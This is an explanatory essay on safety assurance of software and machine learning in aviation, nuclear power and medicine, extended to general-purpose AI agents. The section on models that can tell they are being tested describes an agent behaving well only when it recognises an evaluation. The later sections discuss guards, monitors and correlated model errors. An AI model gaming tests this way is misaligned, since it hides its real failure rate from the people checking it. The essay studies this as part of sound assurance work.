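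Collecting reports achieves little if nobody acts on them. One example, though not caused by software, is the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026) reports that the FAA already had reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, and that controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the data was in the FAA's own systems.

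### Security patches that cannot wait

Most faults become dangerous only when certain conditions arise by chance. An attacker creates those conditions deliberately, so once a security weakness is public, each week spent testing the fix gives attackers another week to exploit it. Reverting to an earlier version, as Airbus did, is seldom an option because that version usually has the same weakness, so the fix usually has to be new code.

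A hurried patch can itself cause harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

In August 2017, FDA approved a patch for about 465,000 implanted pacemakers in the United States, made by a company that Abbott had bought. The patch fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker within radio range drain the battery or alter the heart's pacing, though nobody knew of any such attack. Experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003% of the devices, or about 14, would stop working completely during installation. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, where staff could respond if the pacemaker failed, and FDA advised them to discuss the risks with their doctors first. A failed installation was more dangerous for a patient who depended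 on the pacemaker for every heartbeat than for one who needed it occasionally.

Since 2023, US law has required makers of new medical devices that can connect to the internet to show FDA how they will supply regular security patches, and urgent ones as soon as possible. If a change only strengthens security, the manufacturer doesn't have to make a new submission and wait for FDA to review it. The manufacturer must still check that the patch does nothing else, which is difficult if it replaces a whole operating system component.

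At the other extreme, the task force requires reactor protection programs to be in read-only memory, so that neither a person nor a malfunction can alter them while they run. This also prevents many attacks, and a plant whose protection system accepts no data from outside networks usually has time to test a patch properly. Attackers can still get in through maintenance laptops and memory sticks.

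An infusion pump that takes its drug library from a hospital network cannot be isolated like this. But if the manufacturer has segregated the network software from the motor control software, it can patch the network software every month without changing the motor control software. Each patch still needs an impact analysis to show that it does not alter the doses and commands that reach the motor.

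## How do the three sectors treat software that learns from data?

An engineer can trace a line of an infusion pump's code to a requirement and its tests. Nobody can do this with software that learns from data, because its behaviour comes from its weights, and retraining on a few new examples can change all of them at once.

The FDA has authorised well over a thousand medical devices that contain software trained on data. Aviation authorities are starting with tools that advise pilots, and nuclear plants mainly use AI to search their documents.

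### What tracing and coverage cannot show

Suppose a landing camera must find the runway from five kilometres away in light rain. In ordinary software, a reviewer could trace that requirement to particular lines of code. A neural network has no weights set aside for rain. A weight that helps to find runways in rain may also help in sunshine and at dusk, so nobody can say which requirement it serves or what would go wrong without it.

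Reviewers can trace the program that runs the network, but they learn little from doing so. The program multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats. It may need only fifty lines of code, whether the network has ten thousand weights or ten million.

That also makes structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run, almost useless. Some networks use only smooth functions, with no branches, so one image runs every line. Others replace negative numbers with zero, which adds a branch, but a single image usually produces both outcomes somewhere in the network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100% coverage. Coverage would still be complete if an engineer replaced every weight with a random number, although the network could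 no longer find a runway.

In aviation, coverage also helps developers find code that no requirement calls for. A network may have learned unwanted behaviour too, but developers can't find it by looking for unexecuted lines. Testers will find it only if they happen to try an input that triggers it. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warned that even robust testing may miss defects that lie between test cases.

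Training data partly replaces requirements. If it has no pictures of wet runways reflecting the approach lights, the network may handle such runways badly, even though nobody decided to leave them out. Aviation's worst software failures have come from missing or mistaken requirements, and learning makes such flaws harder to see.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to fill these gaps with "learning assurance", which means showing systematically that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the model performs as required, and that it handles new inputs.

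The developers of the landing camera would begin with its operational domain, the range of conditions in which they claim it works. They might list six conditions, such as visibility, time of day and distance from the runway, and divide each into four ranges. That gives 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. At 100 images per combination, they need 409,600 images. Some combinations will be rare, such as snow at dusk on a short runway. The developers can generate those images in a simulator, but they must then show that the network responds to simulated snow as it does to real snow.

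EASA also expects developers to set standards for the accuracy and completeness of the data, and to record how they produced each version of the model. A reviewer can then trace the rain requirement to a set of rain images and the test results for them, rather than to particular weights in the model.

Developers divide the images into three sets. They train the network on one, use another to compare versions during development, and keep the last for the final test. All images of one airport should go into the same set. Otherwise the network may pass the final test by recognising airports from its training.

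A network generalises if it performs well on new inputs from its operational domain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants a "quantifiable" bound on how far performance could fall. If the developers test a finished network on *n* independent images, one simple bound at 95% confidence is:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 images and a measured error rate of 1%, the true rate should be no higher than about 2.2%. To reduce that margin from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.01, the developers would need about 150 million images.

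The images must also be independent, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames last less than six minutes and might cover only two or three landings. The bound also assumes that the test images resemble what the camera will see in service. If airports install a new kind of runway light, the bound may no longer hold.

Robustness means that small disturbances do not produce large errors. Testers can add glare, noise or dirt on the lens and check whether the network still finds the runway. For small networks, mathematical tools can prove that no disturbance below a certain size changes the answer, but the computing time rises steeply as networks grow.

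Finally, engineers have to move the network from the computers used for training to a small processor on the aircraft. They may, for example, round the weights to save memory. EASA expects them to document each conversion and show that it has not made the network worse. If they later change the processor, they need an impact analysis.

Learning assurance gives reviewers much more to examine than a test score, but it cannot show that a network fails less than once in a billion flight hours, the limit for catastrophic failures. Aviation authorities have therefore restricted what learned software may do.

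### What aviation authorities will accept

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people, a scheme it described in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists a person | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Decides or acts under a person's oversight | Changes the route to avoid a storm while the pilot watches |
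| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Lands the aircraft after the pilot faints |

Level 0 covers automated analysis that has no link to a decision. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels (DALs), which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 display that marks a runway in the wrong place could be far more dangerous than a Level 3 system that adjusts the cabin lights.

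In November 2025 EASA published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for Levels 1 and 2. It responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI across the economy. AVweb reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation.

EASA's technical guidance is further ahead. In June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment. EASA says this version adds Level 3, including operations with nobody present. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules.

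Industry is writing its own standard, which could do for learned software what DO-178C does for ordinary code. The European standards body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the American body SAE International calls it ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the FAA, describes a draft that applies only to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. The draft excludes models that keep learning in service and functions that the hazard analysis places above DAL C, the level for "major" failures. It also leaves out information security and human factors.

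The committee had hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft and gives a target of 31 December 2026.

The slides justify the DAL C limit by the novelty of the technology, but the limit also falls roughly where testing stops being practical. Under aviation rules, a major failure should generally occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 34 computers running continuously could complete in a year. For "hazardous" failures, the next level of severity, the limit is once in ten million hours, and the same test would take those computers a century.

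The FAA began with individual projects instead of a general standard. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and starts with the frozen kind. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility belongs to the designers. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page acknowledges that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

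Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, was one of the first companies to try this route. It built a small network that suggests the best cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. The function is DAL D, the level for minor failures, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. Collins described the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records what evidence it will accept for a novel feature. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing procedures can accommodate learned software. That seems fair for a harmless function, but the case offers little guidance for a network that helps fly the aircraft.

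EASA worried mainly that ED-324 would arrive too late for its new rules. The FAA objected that the draft concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the finished model. It wants measurements of the model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. This is more direct evidence than the FAA gets from DO-178C, which consists mostly of process objectives. The request makes sense because decades of safe flights support DO-178C, and no learning process has a comparable record.

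Researchers are already looking beyond DAL C. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, considers a learned system whose failure could be catastrophic. The report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

### A network with its mistakes written down

The best aviation example of a guarded network is in collision avoidance. Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, includes a version for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, which also advises turning left or right.

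ACAS X chooses its advice from a table that engineers calculate in advance. For each combination of factors such as distance, direction and speed, the table holds a score for every possible piece of advice, and the system picks the advice with the highest score. The table's size is a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a horizontal table for ACAS Xu, about 180 times smaller, takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

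Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space. The networks make mistakes, and a mistake could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. But the table contains all the right answers, so engineers can find the mistakes before the aircraft flies by comparing the network with the table. They store the correct advice for every case where the two differ in what they call a safety net. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the current situation isn't there.

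Suppose a table has a million entries of ten bytes each, or 10 megabytes. If the network gets 97% of them right, the safety net stores the other 30,000, which take 300 kilobytes. A small network might take another 50 kilobytes, so the whole system is nearly 30 times smaller than the table and gives the same advice for every entry.

Christensen and colleagues tried many networks on simplified, open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. The best designs got at least 97% of cases right. Including their safety nets, they took up almost 1,000 times less space than the table for horizontal advice and more than ten times less than the table for vertical advice. The complete ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in these trials, so the savings may not carry over.

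The guarantee also holds only at the points in the table. If the table has entries for distances of 1,000 and 1,200 metres, the comparison does not check the network's advice at 1,100. An earlier study of ACAS Xu closed these gaps by dividing the possible situations into 304,000 boxes and using mathematical tools to check the whole of each box. Any box the tools could not verify went into the safety net. However, the study covered only one pair of aircraft speeds.

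A safety net of this kind solves the verification problem unusually well, because the table is a complete specification. It reproduces any mistakes in the table too, so engineers still have to validate the table. The method would not work for the landing camera, because nobody can make a table of every possible picture with the right answer beside it. (Someone who could would hardly need a network.)

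### Nuclear regulators and the missing number

Nuclear regulators have gone less far than aviation regulators. The main joint statement is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian (CNSC), British (ONR) and American (NRC) regulators, who describe it as neither a requirement nor guidance.

Like EASA, the regulators separate how independently a system acts from how much harm it could do.

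| | AI informs people | AI acts with little or no oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Failure matters little for safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4, such as AI control and protection of the plant |

In region 3, people have time to check the AI's output before they use it. They may not in region 4, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to handle its failure.

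Even a system that seems harmless can affect safety indirectly. The regulators imagine an AI that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip may shut down the reactor. If shutdowns rise from one a year to three, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, the expected number of failed shutdowns triples even though the protection system is unchanged.

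The three regulators state in the paper that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. Nuclear safety analysis relies on such probabilities, so this gap would rule out crediting a learned model with any part of the plant's claimed reliability.

Taken literally, the sentence is too strong. Engineers can test a frozen model that always gives the same output for the same input on tens of thousands of simulated demands, as they did with the protection system at Sizewell B. The 2021 study for the British regulator included a statistical method for supporting reliability claims. Making the demands realistic is difficult, however. Engineers have good simulators for temperature and pressure during an accident, but simulating everything a camera might see is much harder. The result would also apply only to the version of the model tested. The regulators' further claim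 that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems is easier to defend.

Their solution is to rely on the design around the AI. In a hypothetical plant, a model chooses the speed of a cooling pump to save electricity, and a simple conventional controller keeps the speed between 60% and 100%. If every speed in that range is safe, the engineers do not need to know how often the model is wrong. But a model that switched between 60% and 100% every few seconds would stay within the range and might still wreck the pump, so the controller should also limit how fast the speed changes.

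The three regulators are less confident that people can serve as a safeguard. Reactor operators can learn the logic of their present equipment and notice when it goes wrong, but they can't do this with a neural network. They may stop checking a network that is usually right, or ignore good advice from one they distrust.

Later work has mostly been about how existing rules apply. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some needed clarifying. It is now working with French and German organisations on how regulators can use language-processing software, for example to sort reports of events at plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency held a symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025.

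### Searching documents across the fleet

Plants are adopting AI much faster for paperwork. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and several industry groups made an assistant called NIVA available to all of the groups' American commercial member plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that it helps staff navigate huge numbers of documents. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a worker types a question and the software searches the plant's own servers for the answer. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot.

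This keeps AI away from the controls, but it may still affect safety. Suppose a technician asks how tightly to fasten the bolts on a safety valve and the assistant answers from an outdated procedure. The valve may leak when the plant needs it. That would be a region 3 failure, because people had time to check the answer and didn't. A plant could require the technician to confirm the figure in the current procedure.

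If many plants use the same assistant, they may get the same wrong answer. The three regulators had warned that AI deployed at several reactor sites could cause common-cause failures. An industry-wide assistant is a clear example of that risk, even if each plant searches its own documents.

Idaho National Laboratory plans to go much further with PROMETHEUS, a project with the chipmaker Nvidia that POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) calls a "first-of-its-kind demonstration of an autonomous nuclear reactor driven by AI". A demonstration by a government laboratory does not show that regulators would accept AI control of a commercial plant, but it could provide operating data that the industry now lacks.

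### Medicine's thousand devices

The FDA's public list of AI devices reached 1,247 in July 2025. It has been growing by more than 200 a year, so the total is probably close to 1,500 now. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, such as programs that mark suspected bleeding on a brain scan. The list exaggerates medicine's lead over aviation, because many of the devices are small and similar, and aviation regulators approve far fewer products of any kind.

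The FDA cleared more than 95% of the devices through the 510(k) route, by comparing them with products already on sale. The manufacturer often tests the software by comparing its answers on stored images with those of experts. A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine* of 521 authorised AI devices found no published clinical validation for about 43% of them, and randomised trials for only 22. Some manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence that they did not publish, but doctors cannot use that evidence when choosing a product.

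The FDA has asked for more evidence when no clinician interprets the result. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The company tested it on 900 patients at ordinary clinics, against targets set in advance. It detected about 87% of the patients who had significant damage and correctly cleared about 90% of those who didn't.

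In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report results for different patient groups, and plan how to monitor performance after release. Manufacturers can also get some future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

European manufacturers will face extra duties under the AI Act, which treats most medical AI that needs a notified body's approval as high-risk. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, medical AI in Europe still has to meet the ordinary rules for devices.

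### Do recalls support medicine's openness?

Medicine has good reasons to accept learned software sooner than aviation or nuclear power. A clinician usually makes the final decision. Hospitals have millions of stored scans, often with a later diagnosis that shows the right answer. A wrong answer normally harms one patient, while a wrong command in an airliner can kill hundreds of people.

An imperfect program can also be useful. Suppose radiologists working alone find 92 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and a program marks five of the eight they miss. Patients benefit even if the program overlooks ten others that the radiologists find. A manufacturer can measure performance at this level with several hundred scans, whereas demonstrating the reliability of a flight control system would take billions of hours.

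Recall data give these reasons mixed support. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Health Forum*, researchers examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, some more than once, for 182 recalls in all. The most common problem, in 109 recalls, was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

Wrong results therefore reached clinicians fairly often. Somebody noticed the problem in each case, which is some evidence that people catch errors. But a recall doesn't show how long the error lasted or how many patients it affected, and errors that nobody noticed are missing from the data. A radiologist who relies on a program to find bleeding may look less carefully at a scan it has not marked.

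The timing of the recalls is a bigger problem for the argument about test cases. About 43% came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults were there from the start. Recalls were also more common among devices without reported clinical validation. Plenty of scans may exist, but they don't help if a manufacturer tests on only a few hundred from two hospitals, or on none from patients similar to those the device will be used on.

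Other explanations are possible. A recall may concern an ordinary fault in a scanner that happens to include an AI feature. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units and monitor them more closely. The study can't show that clinical trials would have prevented the recalls. Early recalls are still a good reason to ask for trials in ordinary hospitals before a device goes on general sale.

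Every copy of a program makes the same errors, so it is also only partly true that each error harms fewer people. For example, a program might read a million chest X-rays a year, of which 2%, or 20,000, show a collapsed lung. If a bad update cut the share of these that it marks from 94% to 84%, it would leave another 2,000 unmarked. If radiologists found nine out of ten of those without help, they would miss the other 200.

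The 200 patients would fill about one airliner. Investigators would arrive within hours of a plane crash, but these patients would be spread over hundreds of hospitals, each with one or two cases that looked like ordinary human mistakes. To notice the pattern, someone would have to collect later diagnoses from all the hospitals and compare the program's performance before and after the update.

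## Which engineering methods carry over to autonomous AI?

Most machine-learning software that regulators have approved either advises a person or does one narrow task. A general-purpose AI agent may work for hours on tasks its developer never foresaw, with nobody checking each step. Comparing it with a system that is just as autonomous but does only one job helps show which of the older methods still work.

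Automated insulin delivery systems treat people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it, even while the patient is asleep. Commercial systems mostly predict glucose with conventional equations. If a manufacturer used a trained neural network instead, the system would both learn from data and act by itself.

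The agent in this comparison runs on a broadly trained language model. An imaginary company lets it run programs, edit files, browse the web and send email from the company's computers.

Garmin's emergency landing system, Autoland, is autonomous but uses no machine learning. If the pilot of a light aircraft collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system chooses a runway, flies there and lands. The FAA first approved it in 2020 through ordinary aircraft certification, so autonomy alone does not prevent engineers from using the older methods.

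### Eight steps and an unknown use

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise safety engineering in eight steps. The steps depend on someone knowing where a system will operate and what it will do there.

| Step | Insulin delivery | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the surroundings | One patient's body, the sensor, the pump and their known faults | Any computer, website or person the user connects it to |
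| 2. State what the system must do | Keep glucose within a set range | Whatever the user asks |
| 3. Find the hazards | Too much insulin, too little, a false reading, a blocked tube | Different for every task |
| 4. Write safety requirements | For example, a maximum dose per hour | Only general rules, such as "do not destroy data" |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with the hazards | Reviews, simulation and clinical trials | No complete list of hazards to check against |
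| 6. Specify how the system works | Possible, except for the neural network | Mostly impossible, because the behaviour is in the weights |
| 7. Verify the design and code | Ordinary methods for most of it, tests for the network | Mostly tests |
| 8. Argue that the whole is safe | Possible for this device and these patients | No definite use for the argument to cover |

The insulin system has trouble only with steps 6 and 7, and only in one component, while the agent has trouble with all eight steps. Learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, and generality makes steps 1 to 5 difficult. Generality is probably the more serious problem, because Bloomfield and Rushby trace aviation's software accidents to those five steps.

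Suppose an online shop and a hospital each use the same agent to delete duplicate records. A mistake may cost a customer a discount at the shop, but at the hospital it may cancel a patient's chemotherapy appointment. The model's developer cannot list that second hazard without knowing about the hospital.

Leveson's hazard analysis method, which examines each command a controller can give, has the same difficulty. The insulin program has only a few commands, so analysts can examine them all. An agent that can run programs can give any command the computer accepts, and it can write new programs that add more.

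The surroundings of a nuclear plant are too varied to list, so engineers choose "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. A plant that can survive the largest wave can also survive smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could choose an adequate set of these events for AI. An agent's tasks can't be ranked on a single scale of size, and an agent that can safely handle a large payment may still leak a short document.

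The voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul concentrated on worst cases, such as hostile users and catastrophic harm. Bloomfield and Rushby find this approach plausible but complain that nobody explained how the cases were chosen. They propose taking a range of representative applications through all eight steps. The range would include everyday applications, because a small harm can become intolerable when millions of people use the same model. This would show whether the available methods are good enough for at least the applications examined.

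The proposal gives engineers something definite to analyse, but the results apply only to the applications they choose. Engineers who study an agent that answers customers' emails and another that repairs software learn little about one that manages a hospital's appointments. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that people use systems in ways their designers did not intend.

The company that deploys an agent can do more by restricting it. It might give the agent access only to unpaid invoices and let it do nothing except match them with orders. The company can then describe the environment the agent works in and list the hazards, much as the maker of an insulin system does. But it has to give up most of the generality that made the agent attractive.

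### A billionth from a thousand samples

Statistical testing requires test cases that resemble real use and testers who can recognise a failure. The insulin system meets both conditions fairly well. Its main input is a series of glucose readings, and a dangerously low reading is an obvious failure. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests before clinical trials. Developers can use it to simulate thousands of nights, but they still need real patients to find out what it leaves out.

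*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a more general certificate for AI. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the certificate covers. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails in those conditions. The tools need only the model's outputs, so an outside assessor can use them without seeing the model's weights.

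RoMA starts with an input that the model classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would exceed a set threshold. The other tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

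Suppose the scores for 1,000 copies average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.40. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution puts only about one score in a billion beyond it. Supporting the same figure by direct testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. The 1,000 scores were probably all well below 0.40, so nearly all the evidence for "one in a billion" comes from assuming that scores still follow a normal distribution far beyond the data.

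Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values on small collision-avoidance networks. On a language model whose inputs contained random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, yet the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

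The margin that gRoMA adds is an even bigger obstacle to extreme claims. It comes from the same kind of bound that applies to tests of a landing camera. To bring the margin down to *m* with 99% confidence, testers need:

*n* = ln 100 / (2*m*²)

For a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 23,000 pictures, which is practical. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, it is 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl use 10⁻⁹ per hour as the target for their example, a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, but they call the example a proof of concept and leave certifying a real system to later work.

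The method also starts only from pictures that the model already classifies correctly. It measures how often a disturbance makes a correct answer wrong, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the model misses in a clear picture. The certificate does not cover attacks or conditions outside the agreed range, and random sampling may miss a narrow set of dangerous inputs. The method could still be useful for a neural network that predicts glucose, provided the authority sets a modest target and the manufacturer separately tests how often the undisturbed predictions are wrong.

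The method suits agents poorly. An agent's inputs are mostly text, and there is no obvious way to define a small change in a sentence, since inserting "not" adds only three letters but reverses the meaning. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. An agent's output is also a long series of actions, so testers often have no single right answer to compare it with.

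### When the model can tell that it is a test

Unlike a glucose predictor, which receives the same kind of numbers in a trial as at home, an AI agent may receive clues that it is in a test, such as invented company names, an empty calendar or a password that is suspiciously easy to find. If its behaviour depends on those clues, the tests don't show how it will behave in use. In a 2025 experiment, leading language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could.

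Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, which gives it a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the testers would claim with 95% confidence that it fails in no more than 0.3% of tasks, when the true rate is 1%. More tests of the same kind would not correct the mistake, because they would only measure the lower rate more precisely.

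Testers can make tests more realistic by using copies of real tasks and real computers. But they also have to show that the agent cannot tell a test from real use, which engineers never had to show for a reactor protection system.

### What can a guard measure?

A guard, the simple component that overrides a complex one at a safety limit, needs something to measure and a safe state to switch to. Insulin delivery has both, with some complications. Doctors generally treat a glucose level below 70 milligrams per decilitre as too low. But insulin keeps working for hours and can't be removed, so a guard has to account for the insulin already active in the body, because waiting for a reading of 70 would make it act too late.

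Suppose a patient's glucose is 130 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50. Without food, (130 − 70)/50, or 1.2 units, would lower it to the limit of 70. If 0.9 units from earlier doses are still active, the guard can allow at most 0.3 more, even if the neural network recommends two. But if the sensor might read 20 mg/dL too high, as little as 0.8 units could lower glucose to 70. The patient already has more than that active, so the guard should block the dose.

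This calculation is short enough for engineers to check completely, but a doctor has to set the patient's figures, which can change with exercise or illness. The guard also uses the same sensor as the network, so a second limit, on the total insulin delivered per hour, would give some protection if the sensor failed badly. Stopping the pump is safe for an hour or two, but a patient who gets no insulin for many hours can become dangerously ill, so the system has to wake someone.

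Autoland has similar measurable limits for altitude, airspeed and distance from the ground. Researchers have applied the idea to other autonomous machines. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, describes a monitor that checked the distance between a warehouse robot and a person in a simulation. In another case, monitors on a robotic arm for catching space debris detected faults researchers had deliberately introduced. Tests on the physical arm also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

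No instrument measures whether an action on a computer is harmful. Deleting 10,000 files may free up space or destroy a company's accounts, and an email with a spreadsheet attached may be a report to the auditors or a leak. The harm depends on what the files mean, who should have them and what happens later, which a simple program cannot work out. Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable on their own, such as copying a confidential file to a folder and later sharing the folder.

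Guards can still enforce narrower limits on an agent.

| Limit | What enforces it | Harm it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of up to $500 a day, to known suppliers only | The bank | Paying a false invoice from a known supplier |
| Connections to listed addresses only | A separate network filter | Sending confidential data to a listed address |
| No permission to change backups | The storage system | Damaging the current files |
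| At most 20 emails an hour | The mail server | One email to the wrong person |

With the first limit, the agent cannot pay out more than $15,000 in a 30-day month, whatever the model does, and nobody needs to understand the model's weights to be confident of that. But the limit has to be outside the agent's control. A network filter gives little protection if the agent can use the administrator's password to change the settings.

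*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature of the methods it covered, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, the guarantees from monitoring cover only one or a few steps at a time. The survey also highlights a study in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, a guard might let an agent cancel a customer's flight but stop it from booking the replacement, leaving the customer stranded. An agent often has no safe state in the middle of a task, because some actions, such as sending an email that somebody has since read, cannot be undone.

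Another language model could read each email and judge whether it is harmful. Many developers use models this way, and these monitors probably catch many mistakes. But such a monitor is neither simple nor strongly assured, so engineers would regard it as a second version of the complex system.

### Language models make the same mistakes

A second version helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. The insulin system's backups can easily be different, because the guard uses a line of arithmetic and a patient who doubts the sensor can test a drop of blood. The obvious checker for an agent is another language model, perhaps from a different company.

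*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get independent answers.

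Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it looks especially plausible, so random choice is an unfair baseline for measuring shared errors. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how attractive each wrong option was. Pairs drawn from 38 models still shared more errors than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou also found a way to choose pairs with fewer excess shared errors, using file compression to measure how similar two models' answers to unrelated questions were. The excess was about half as large among the least similar pairs as among the most similar.

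If models agree on a wrong answer, the reason hardly matters to someone relying on their majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one. Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

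Voting has done better with computer programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents wrote 48 programs, in three languages, that passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line.

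Even so, majority votes among three programs failed 131 times on average, against 387 for a single program. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and two other programs can easily outvote it. Voting was less effective against the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

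*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of work, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. The gain would have been more than twice as large if the programs had failed independently, and it was even smaller when one model wrote all five.

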